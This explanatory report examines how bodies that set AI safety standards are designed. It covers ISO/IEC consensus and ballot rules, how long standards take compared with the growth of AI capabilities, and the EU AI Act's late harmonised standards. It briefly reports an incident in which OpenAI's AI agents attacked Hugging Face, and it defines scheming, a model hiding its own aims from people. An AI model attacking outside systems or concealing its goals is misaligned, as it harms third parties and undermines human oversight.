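# How to design bodies that set AI safety standards while AI capabilities change quickly

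## What does a body that sets AI safety standards do, and what kinds are there?

AI safety standards are published documents that set out how organisations should test, secure or manage AI systems. Most are voluntary. Engineers, company staff, civil servants, academics and sometimes campaigners write them, usually in committees. Governments then rely on these standards because few legislatures employ people who could specify adequate risk management for a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Standards bodies differ in who drafts the text, whom the drafters must consult, who can block publication and who pays for the work. Those choices influence how soon a standard appears and whether the people it affects have good reason to accept it.

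The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the most prominent standards organisations, run a joint subcommittee on AI. They define a standard as a document that is established by consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi), which draws on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, adopts this definition because broader ones cover too many kinds of document to analyse. The definition is too narrow for comparing institutions, because it excludes texts that appointed experts or a government office wrote without a consensus process, even though developers might follow them in the same way. This report therefore counts as a standard any published document that sets out requirements, test methods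 or guidance for repeated use.

Even the wide sense of "standard" excludes AI principles. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) separates standards from the many lists of principles, such as fairness or accountability, which give a developer little idea of what to do in practice.

### Process, performance and test method

A standard can cover how an organisation is managed. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI example, requires companies that follow it to set an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibility and review how these arrangements are working. It sets no threshold for how safe a particular model must be, so a company could in principle comply and still release a dangerous one. Firms including Anthropic have begun to use it, though the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described this as an exception to the generally low take-up of international AI standards.

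A performance standard sets a level that the system itself must reach. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such a standard might require a model to refuse at least 99% of requests for help making a nerve agent. That figure is hypothetical, and agreeing on a real one is the hard part. Roberts and Ziosi look most closely at fairness, where discrimination law varies between countries and no universal formula exists for a fair result. A committee would therefore have to settle a moral and legal dispute before it could set a maximum permissible bias.

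Test methods are often easier to agree on. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes sources of bias in AI systems, statistical metrics for assessing it and ways of treating it. With a common metric, two laboratories can compare their results even if they disagree about how much bias is too much. The document does not deal specifically with large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi question how well it applies to them. Performance levels depend on test methods, so the 99 refusals in the nerve-agent example mean very little until everyone uses the same requests and grades the answers the same way.

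### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard is voluntary unless something makes it binding, and legislation does so most directly. American lawmakers and agencies often incorporate a privately written standard by reference, which means that the legal text cites the document and makes its contents mandatory. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, call private standards one of the main sources of mandatory safety measures, and the preferred source in US law.

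European legislators more often pass a law in general terms and leave standards organisations to supply the detail in harmonised standards, as they did with the AI Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a firm following it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A firm may comply in another way, but it must then show for itself that it meets the requirements. World Trade Organization rules give standards weaker support. They encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, but Roberts and Ziosi note that the exceptions are so broad that national rules diverge anyway.

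Buyers can also create obligations. A hospital buying an AI system can write a standard into the contract, and a ministry can require a certificate from every bidder. In some industries, a few dominant buyers have used such requirements to change the behaviour of whole supply chains. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to happen less in AI, because firms in every sector use the same general-purpose models and no single group of customers has as much leverage.

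Insurance and liability work more slowly. An insurer can make compliance with a standard a condition of cover, or charge more without it. After an accident, a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may treat published standards as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Compliance is rarely a complete defence, and breaching a voluntary standard does not by itself prove negligence, but a company that ignored a well-known standard will have to explain why. Regulators can reason in a similar way. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had repeatedly hinted that following independent standards might help show that a company complies with the laws the agency enforces.

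### Four jobs that people confuse

The term "AI standards body" can describe an organization that does any of four jobs: writing a standard, testing a system or company against it, certifying the result, and enforcing the standard when someone breaks it. Testing produces a finding, for instance that a model refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests. Certification formally declares that the finding meets the standard, so that customers and authorities can rely on it. Enforcement requires legal or contractual power, for example to fine a developer, expel it from a scheme or keep its product off the market.

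ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A company that wants to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 hires a separate certification firm to audit its practices. Someone also has to check the certification firms, which is called accreditation. After a series of workshops in 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended studying which outside organisations the US government should designate to accredit certification firms, so that the firms would judge compliance with AI standards consistently.

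Governments have begun to divide these jobs in different ways. California enacted two laws in 2026. SB 813 deals with how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets requirements for their independence, CIO Dive reported. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI. A new regulator would enforce the duties and the Australian AI Safety Institute would contribute technical expertise, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman. Three bills and draft bills in the US Congress would centralise more of the work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to establish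 an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. The power to block a model's release is separate from the power to block the text of a standard, and a body may well have only one of them.

Payment can also differ from job to job. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR was not testing against a formal standard, but a tester doing so would need the same kind of access, and the company being tested would be the obvious supplier.

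### A right to be heard and a power to block

Consultation means hearing from affected groups before making a decision. Drafters publish a text and invite comments. They may also hold meetings, and they may have to answer every comment. They then decide, and objectors cannot stop them. A consensus procedure gives objectors more influence, though how much depends on the details of the procedure.

ISO and IEC have had a single rulebook for their committees since 5 October 2026, the date ISO (2026) announced to its members that May. The rulebook defines consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous (ISO/IEC, 2026). No important group of interested parties may maintain its opposition on a substantial issue, and the committee must have tried to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments.

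Under these rules, an objection counts as "sustained opposition" if someone has expressed it at a minuted meeting, an important part of a concerned interest maintains it, and it is incompatible with the consensus of the rest of the committee. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are "concerned". If they judge that an objection does not qualify, they record it and carry on. If it does qualify, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, because ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". Objectors who lose at this point can appeal.

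The consensus rule therefore gives a lone objector a well-documented hearing but little else. National standards bodies have a firmer power to block a draft in the ballot that follows, where the test of sustained opposition no longer applies. Some of these bodies have committed to participating actively in the committee. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from these participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

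If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, eight countries can block a draft that the other 22 support, at least for a time. Support would be 73 per cent, above the two-thirds threshold, but the votes against would exceed a quarter of the total. After a failed ballot, the leaders may put a revised draft to another vote, send the text back for more comments or turn it into a technical specification, a lesser type of document. The committee can also cancel the project.

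How widely a standards body consults is a separate choice from who it allows to block a text. In the joint committees of ISO and IEC, each country has one vote. A company or charity has no vote there and must work through its national body. ISO's *Guidance for National Standards Bodies* reminds members that they should consult at home and reach positions that balance their country's interests. A consumer group may therefore be heard within a consensus system without having the power to block a text. Similarly, a panel of experts could take comments from far more people than any committee can seat without giving any of them that power.

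### Five kinds of body

In a consensus committee, delegates of countries or affected groups negotiate the text and publish it once they have reached consensus and passed a vote. ISO and IEC committees also take comments from partner organisations, and a large enough minority of the voting members can block the text. National bodies pay for much of the system through dues and their own spending, and participants contribute time and travel. Standards organisations recover some of the cost by selling the documents. O'Keefe and colleagues note that these often cost hundreds of dollars each.

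In expert drafting, an authority appoints independent specialists to write the text. They consult widely and then decide what to include. The European Commission used this procedure for its 2025 code of practice on general-purpose AI models. Commenters cannot block the text, but the authority can decline to approve it. The authority also usually pays for the process.

When a government body sets standards, officials write them, normally after a public consultation. Affected groups cannot block a standard themselves, though ministers, legislators or judges may be able to overrule the officials. Taxes provide most of the funding, sometimes supplemented by fees from the firms that the rules cover.

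A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that sets and applies rules for the firms that fund it, sometimes under a government supervisor. Its staff and committees write the rules, and member firms can get their views heard most easily. The board can block a proposal, as can the supervisor if there is one. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would follow this model (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The plan is based on a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expected the funding to "likely mostly come from industry" (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*).

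Licensed private bodies are organisations, usually several at once, that a government authorises to set standards for developers or to verify that developers meet them. California's SB 813 provides a voluntary framework for verification, in which a state agency oversees the verifiers and convenes working groups to gather stakeholders' views on safety standards, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. The government can control such bodies by refusing or withdrawing their licences, and the developers that hire them would normally pay them.

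| Kind of body | Who writes | Who gets a hearing | Who can block the text | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus committee | Delegates of countries or affected groups | Members, partner organisations, and others through national bodies | A large enough minority of voting members | National bodies, participants, buyers of the documents |
| Expert drafting | Appointed independent experts | Anyone the experts consult | The appointing authority | Usually the appointing authority |
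| Government body | Officials | The public and affected groups | Ministers, legislators or courts | Taxpayers, sometimes firms through fees |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Its staff and committees | Mainly member firms, others if the rules provide for it | Its board, and any government supervisor | Member firms |
| Licensed private bodies | Each licensed body, or the state where the bodies only verify | Whoever the licence terms or the state include | The licensing government | Usually the developers that hire them |

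## How long does consensus take, and how much do AI systems change meanwhile?

ISO and IEC take an international standard through six stages, from proposal to publication, and ISO's planning schedules allow 18 to 36 months for the work. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Roberts and Ziosi report that the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and the procedure gives those countries repeated chances to comment, object and vote.

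### From proposal to publication

A committee may first spend up to 24 months informally studying a subject that is not yet ready for a standard. The formal procedure starts when a national standards body or another authorised organisation submits a proposal. The participating countries vote on it by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks, though the committee's chair can shorten this to eight. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and ISO/IEC disregard negative votes submitted without a written reason. In a committee with 17 or more participating members, at least five of those voting in favour must also nominate experts to do the work.

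These experts then write a working draft. According to ISO's website, they act as independent specialists, not national delegates, and continue until they agree on a text. ISO and IEC set no fixed length for this stage.

Member countries have eight weeks to comment on the resulting committee draft. The chair can extend this to 16 weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. Its secretariat has four weeks to circulate the comments and propose a meeting, a revised draft or a move to the enquiry ballot. Two participating countries can force a committee meeting by objecting to a plan to revise or advance the draft. If the meeting ends without agreement, the secretariat has up to 12 weeks to circulate a new draft, and the comment period starts again. ISO and IEC do not limit the number of rounds. The chair judges when the countries have reached consensus and, if in doubt, can rely on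 a two-thirds vote. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree and the draft is good enough.

In the enquiry ballot, every national body has 12 weeks to vote, including those that took no part in the drafting. To pass, a draft needs the usual two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee wants to make technical changes in response to comments, the chair can send the new version to a final ballot or hold one more enquiry vote, lasting eight weeks. A repeat vote on a failed draft that has been revised also lasts eight weeks.

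The final ballot lasts six weeks and has the same thresholds. ISO and IEC allow no technical changes at this stage, so national bodies can only accept or reject the text, and any comments are kept for the next review. If the draft fails, the committee can resubmit it as a committee draft, enquiry draft or final draft, publish it as a technical specification, or abandon it. If it passes, ISO and IEC should publish it within six weeks.

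With default lengths and no failed votes, the four rounds of voting and commenting add up to 38 weeks. ISO and IEC also allow time for preparing documents. Once a committee has reached consensus, its secretariat has 16 weeks to finish the enquiry draft. After the 12-week ballot, it has another 16 weeks to prepare the final text. The central office then has 12 weeks to send out the text, followed by six weeks of voting and up to six weeks for publication. If everyone uses the full allowance, 68 weeks pass between agreement in the committee and publication, even if no country blocks the standard. For the last 24 of those weeks, nobody can add a newly discovered risk or a better test to the text.

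### Where the figure of three years comes from

The often-quoted figure of about three years for an ISO standard is a fair description of the default plan, but it is not an average of how long committees have actually taken. A target-date planner from ISO has three tracks, of 18, 24 and 36 months. An older ISO planner treats three years as the default and two years as accelerated, and describes the times for each stage as maximums that committees can shorten. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, gives up to 36 months for the default path and as little as nine for the shortest one.

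ISO's planner also excludes the 12-week ballot on the proposal and any preliminary study, because it counts time only from when members approve the proposal. A standard that a country proposed in January 2027 would appear around April 2030 on the 36-month track. The 24-month track would halve the drafting time, from about two years to one, but both tracks allow roughly another year between the enquiry draft and publication. Skipping the final ballot saves only about a month.

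Since October 2026, the planned three years has also been a limit. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage, where the final ballot takes place, within 36 months. They cancel it at 30 months if it has not reached the earlier enquiry stage. A committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. Slides by the Japanese standards bodies, JISC/JSA (2026), suggest that the previous limit was five years. A project that used its extension and every later allowance could still take about four and a half years from the approval of the proposal to publication.

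Some public accounts of the procedure have not been updated to match these rules. ISO's own web page on voting still describes a two-month final ballot and approval of proposals by simple majority.

A deadline might make a committee that faces cancellation work faster, but it does not help countries agree, so the committee might also drop the contested parts of a draft or settle for a less demanding text. In *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-standing member of the ISO/IEC committee on information security expects the tighter timescales to affect both how committees plan their work and the nature of the standards they produce. The rules are too new for anyone to know how large that effect will be.

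### How much AI systems change in three years

METR, a non-profit evaluator, tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Across models released since 2019, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days.

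More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's horizon for an 80 per cent success rate. Anthropic estimated roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) over a process that takes m months. With a doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, the horizon doubles about 5.6 times during a 36-month process and grows about 48-fold. With a doubling time of four months, it doubles nine times and grows 512-fold.

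| Length of the process | Growth if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.6-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 18 months | 6.9-fold | 23-fold |
| 24 months | 13-fold | 64-fold |
| 36 months | 48-fold | 512-fold |
| 48 months | 175-fold | 4,096-fold |

Suppose a committee begins work when the best models can handle tasks that take a person an hour, and publishes its standard three years later. By then, the best models can handle tasks that take a person about six working days at the slower rate, or about three months at the faster rate.

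These calculations are illustrations, not forecasts, because small changes in the doubling time greatly change the result. METR's January table also gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean growth of about 5,000-fold in three years. Still, horizons grew roughly 200-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026 and had a horizon of about 12 hours by METR's estimate. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, too little to change the overall scale of growth.

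A longer time horizon matters to a standards committee mainly because it changes what evaluators have to test. They can grade the answers of a model that only answers questions, but if a model works alone for days, they have to examine a long series of actions, any of which might be harmful. The time horizon does not measure how dangerous a model is, however. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, and a model could give harmful chemical advice in a reply that takes seconds.

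No one can confirm the largest numbers in the table with today's tests, either. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It had already estimated that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours".

A fixed set of test questions can quickly stop being useful. The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

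The test remained useful for about 14 months, less time than ISO's fastest planning track takes. A committee that chose it on launch day to detect exceptional mathematical ability would have published its standard after the test could no longer separate the best models. Epoch also had to correct the questions, and its June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

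A safety test can remain useful even after a model refuses every dangerous request in it, since that is the result the developer wanted. It can become less useful once the requests are public, because a developer can train a model to refuse those particular ones, and attackers can look for wordings that the test does not include.

### Which parts of a standard go out of date

Numerical thresholds become outdated especially quickly. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used at least 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. SB 1047, a California safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10^26. Mueller and Yoo argue that such thresholds were outdated within months. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less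 training computation, though analysts dispute how cheap its training was. Other developers were finding ways to improve answers by using more computation when a model responds. Training thresholds don't count that computation, so this change weakens them whatever DeepSeek's training cost.

Both numbers appeared in legislation, and Mueller and Yoo present them as evidence against regulation. But they would have become outdated just as fast in an ISO standard, so the important factor is how quickly the responsible body can replace them.

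Test methods can also become unsuitable when developers build a different kind of system. Roberts and Ziosi explain that researchers have well-established ways to reduce bias in systems that sort things into categories. If a program screens job applicants, an employer can count how many it selects from each group. A large language model writes text for many purposes, so there is no single result to count, and many existing standards do not fit it well.

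Even a list of risks can become outdated quickly. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its models, in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the latest model available to the public. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that later OpenAI models such as o1 were much more capable and raised dangers that the framework did not cover. One was scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from people. The policy fell behind in little over a year, even though OpenAI could change it without persuading any other company or country.

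Requirements for management processes stay relevant longer than specific tests do. A requirement to assess risks before release, put a named person in charge and investigate incidents makes sense for both a chatbot and an agent that works alone for a week. These requirements last partly because they leave hard questions open, such as which tests are good enough. Unless someone else answers that question, a company can follow the process faithfully while using an obsolete test.

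Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed worried that a certificate for a language model might also soon lose its value, because developers keep changing the models. They thought certifying the organisation instead might work better.

ISO and IEC require committees to review the standards they publish. A committee gives each standard a "stability date", until which it expects the text to stay the same. This date can be up to five years away for a first edition, and each later confirmation can add up to 12 years. A committee may start a revision sooner, even while the original is still in its enquiry ballot. The revision does not need a new proposal vote, but it goes through the later stages again, starting with a working draft. Committees cannot use the simpler correction procedure for information that has merely become outdated, so changing one obsolete threshold takes a new project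 unless the committee has put the number in a document that it can update faster.

### Should standards organisations "standardise the frontier"?

Roberts and Ziosi think that traditional standards organisations should leave the newest technical problems to others. For their study at Oxford, they held semi-structured interviews with people who wrote standards at traditional organisations, worked for competing bodies such as industry consortia, or used standards in government or business. This deliberate mix of roles matters because people who write standards for a living may overestimate what standards can do. One interviewee said that to some of them, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

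The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer. They valued the traditional organisations' reputation and established procedures. They also described four problems: companies have little reason to adopt the standards, committees struggle with moral disputes, some affected groups can barely take part, and the technology changes too fast.

The problems with participation and speed make each other worse. ISO's shortest track takes 18 months, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs longer than that to become comfortable with the process. Some participants said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work. Many of the new members could not attend consistently, so people arrived late and reopened questions the group had nearly agreed on.

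Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses. New bodies could replace the traditional organisations, as happened with internet standards. The traditional organisations could make more use of their accelerated procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi believe these would still be slower than newer institutions and could weaken the scrutiny that makes consensus standards valuable. They prefer the third response, which is to divide the work between old and new bodies. ISO and similar organisations would write process and management standards for well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems. Industry consortia and government AI safety institutes would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems, such as how to evaluate a new model. For example, an ISO standard could require a company to evaluate its model, and a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons could supply the test.

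The study is good evidence of what experienced people see as the obstacles, but weaker evidence about frontier safety in general, because Roberts and Ziosi looked at fairness in language models and say the case is not meant to represent every area. Countries would probably find it easier to agree that a model should not help someone make a nerve agent than to agree on what is fair, although the tests for such help might change just as fast. The conclusion about speed applies better to frontier safety than the conclusion about values does, because standards go through the same stages and ballots whatever the subject.

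Their division of work also leaves the most important decisions to whoever writes the tests. If an ISO standard says only that a company must test its model properly, how demanding the standard is depends on the test, which might be written by a consortium of the companies that have to pass it. Roberts and Ziosi want standards organisations to build stronger relationships with these newer bodies and rely on them informally for technical detail, but they found that links with AI safety institutes appeared weak.

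Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives formal standards bodies a larger role. He wants organisations such as ISO and IEC to agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something highly dangerous. Companies could then refer to the list in their safety policies. Each company now sets its own thresholds, and the wording can be loose. OpenAI's framework, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and reasonable people could disagree about when a model provides it.

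A common list would make companies easier to compare, but Pistillo also wants it updated regularly as knowledge improves, which is what a three-year procedure does worst. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could build a preliminary consensus first. Much like Roberts and Ziosi, he would have a faster body do the early technical work and a slower one make the result official. But they disagree about whether the official document should contain the capability measures at all.

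### Are private standards faster than laws?

Technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Mueller and Yoo, who cite a 2011 chapter by Gary Marchant for the term, see two causes. Regulators have to complete slow procedures, such as public comment periods, impact analyses and reviews by other agencies, and then repeat many of them to update a rule. They also learn about new developments late, because they do not work in the laboratories that produce them.

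Mueller and Yoo believe that private consensus standards can reduce both problems. A perfect system would be democratic, expert, precise, quick and cheap to enforce, but they accept that no institution can be all of these at once. They follow the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an impossible one. They call private standards the most promising "second-best" among the available options. Engineers from the companies building AI can contribute what they know, a new group can form without waiting for legal authority, and its standards can apply across borders.

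The claim that standards are faster than legislation is hard to sustain for ISO and IEC. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it on 13 June 2024, about 38 months later. That time included a substantial rewrite after ChatGPT's release, which Mueller and Yoo use as an example of slow regulation. A standard on ISO's 36-month track takes about 39 months, including the proposal ballot. California's legislature was much quicker with SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024 and had passed both chambers by the end of August, though the governor vetoed it.

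These comparisons are rough because the AI Act covers far more than a single standard would, and a law may not apply until years after it is adopted. But Europe's legislators left much of the technical detail to standards committees, which missed their deadlines and so delayed the law's application.

The argument about late information also assumes that the people building frontier models sit on the committees. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from traditional standards organisations and preferred to work with more agile ones. A committee without those companies may learn about new capabilities from public announcements, as regulators do.

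Mueller and Yoo anticipate part of this criticism, conceding that standards organisations often recreate the delays of government because the procedures that slow them down also make the outcome legitimate. Majority votes and short comment periods would be faster, but they could leave a minority feeling ignored and exclude groups that lack the staff to respond in time. Mueller and Yoo also warn against setting standards too early. In the 1980s, ISO designed a complete architecture for computer networks before engineers had tested enough of it in practice, and the result was too complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a more informal body, approved designs that people had already built and shown to work, and its protocols became the basis of the internet.

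This history suggests that some private bodies, though not necessarily all, can move faster than a legislature, especially if they are free to depart from procedures like ISO's. It is less certain that such a body could succeed with AI safety. Roberts and Ziosi note that internet companies needed common protocols for their products to connect, so they had a commercial reason to adopt whatever worked. AI models can function without a common safety standard, and much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people outside the company that built it. A developer therefore has less to gain from following a strict standard unless a government or a large customer insists.

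## What happened when a European consensus committee was asked to write the AI Act's standards?

A company that follows the standards for the EU's AI Act gains a presumption of conformity with the law, whereas most AI standards offer companies little reward for following them. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write the Act's standards by April 2025. By the time the first one took legal effect in October 2026, the EU had postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to explain.

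### What the AI Act leaves to standards

The standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include systems that employers use to screen job applicants and systems that police use in investigations. The AI Act requires the companies that provide these systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make the systems accurate, robust and secure. But the Act does not specify how accurate a recruitment tool must be or how to test its accuracy.

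Since 1985, under the New Approach, EU lawmakers have limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described this history in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudswoman, who was investigating how open the process was. According to the Commission's guide to AI standards, the presumption of conformity also shifts the burden of proof to any authority that doubts a company's compliance.

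The New Approach developed around physical products such as toys and lifts. An engineer can measure how much weight a lift cable holds, but nobody can similarly measure whether a hiring system respects the right to equal treatment. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a January 2025 reply to a campaign group that adding fundamental rights to product safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

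The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (how a company shows that its system meets the requirements). It does not write the standards itself, but seven of its officials follow the work as non-voting observers. The Commission cannot stop the standards organisations from publishing a text, but it can deny the text legal effect by not citing it in the Official Journal.

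### A committee of hundreds

The request went to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body, which also runs a "mirror committee" to follow the work and prepare the country's position.

More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in JTC 21's May 2025 meeting in Norway, and over 1,000 more were in the mirror committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the standards community had seen. Another 17 organisations, including trade union and consumer bodies, can comment on drafts as partners.

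Four working groups do most of the drafting. Group 2 covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment; Group 3 covers datasets and bias; Group 4 covers transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness; and Group 5 covers cybersecurity. Group 1 advises on strategy and looks for gaps and contradictions between the drafts. Because the drafts overlap, one group can delay another. For example, the cybersecurity group had to align its text with the other groups before it could send a draft to the Commission.

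### The missed deadlines

The original request, M/593, gave JTC 21 about 23 months, but the law was unfinished for most of that time. The EU published the final AI Act in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, reported in December that the Commission was still drafting an amendment to its request. The Commission adopted the new version, M/613, in June 2025, two months after the original deadline.

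Official accounts of the new deadline differ. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides by the JTC 21 secretariat for national officials, gives August 2026. The earlier date would have been unrealistic from the start, because CEN and CENELEC had already announced that the standards would not be ready until 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* in April 2025. The committee also missed the August 2026 date for all but one standard.

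The secretariat's slides listed three reasons for the delay: the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, building consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that the main problem was a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Even a committee of hundreds can have this shortage if few members know how to specify, for example, a test of robustness. The group working on datasets still needed more contributions that December.

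### How much of the delay did consensus cause?

Some of the delay would have occurred no matter who wrote the standards. A panel of experts or a government office would also have had to start drafting before the law was finished, then revise its drafts to match the final text. It would have had little existing work to draw on because, as Smith points out, the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established state of the art.

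JTC 21 could not always use existing international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered how companies should manage AI, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, so the committee had to write a new standard. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differed fundamentally in the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system.

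Checks by the Commission, which had ordered the standards, also added work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together. Later that year the Commission found that the cybersecurity draft needed several improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The rewrite resulted from the Commission's findings rather than from a dispute between committee members.

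Consensus had a more direct effect on the risk management standard. In June 2025, Group 2 put two drafts to internal ballots, and both received many comments, according to ETUC. By November the group had dealt with requests to reconsider the risk management draft's definitions and general requirements, but it was still arguing over the process companies would have to follow. In December it was finishing its review of more than 400 such requests. To save time, it had already set aside material for a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up in 2026.

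Yet the same group, under the same rules, agreed unanimously on the quality management draft on 14 October 2025. Companies have run quality management systems for decades, so the experts had familiar practices to build on. For a risk management standard, they have to answer harder questions, such as which harms to count and how much risk is acceptable. Consensus procedures seem to be slow mainly when members disagree about something important.

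AI's novelty does not fully explain the delay, either. Smith gives several examples of late European standards, including one for cement, a long-established material, that has been under revision for over a decade.

No one can say how many months each cause added, and the total depends on the starting date. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard in July 2026, about 38 months after the first request but only 24 months after the EU published the final Act. Two years is the middle of ISO's three planning tracks. Counted from the Act's publication, the first standard therefore took a normal amount of time for a consensus document, and the Commission's timetable was too short for the procedure it had chosen. By October 2026, the other standards had taken 27 months from publication and still had no known completion date.

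### The fast track of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all the standards work of the two organisations, postponed new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, to keep experts working on those it had requested. Between 14 and 16 October, the boards adopted an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

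As in ISO's procedure, a working group agrees on a draft, and national standards bodies then comment and vote on it in an enquiry. They normally vote again on the revised text, in a ballot that CEN and CENELEC call the Formal Vote.

Under the package, a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a Formal Vote. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next edition, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

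Working group members could thus still comment on the six drafts but had much less power to hold them back. National bodies could still reject a draft in the enquiry, but they no longer had a second vote. Suppose a country likes a draft on bias except for one badly designed test. Under the normal procedure, it can vote yes in the enquiry, ask for a change, and vote no later if the test is still there. On the fast track, it must either reject a draft it mostly supports or accept the bad test until the next edition.

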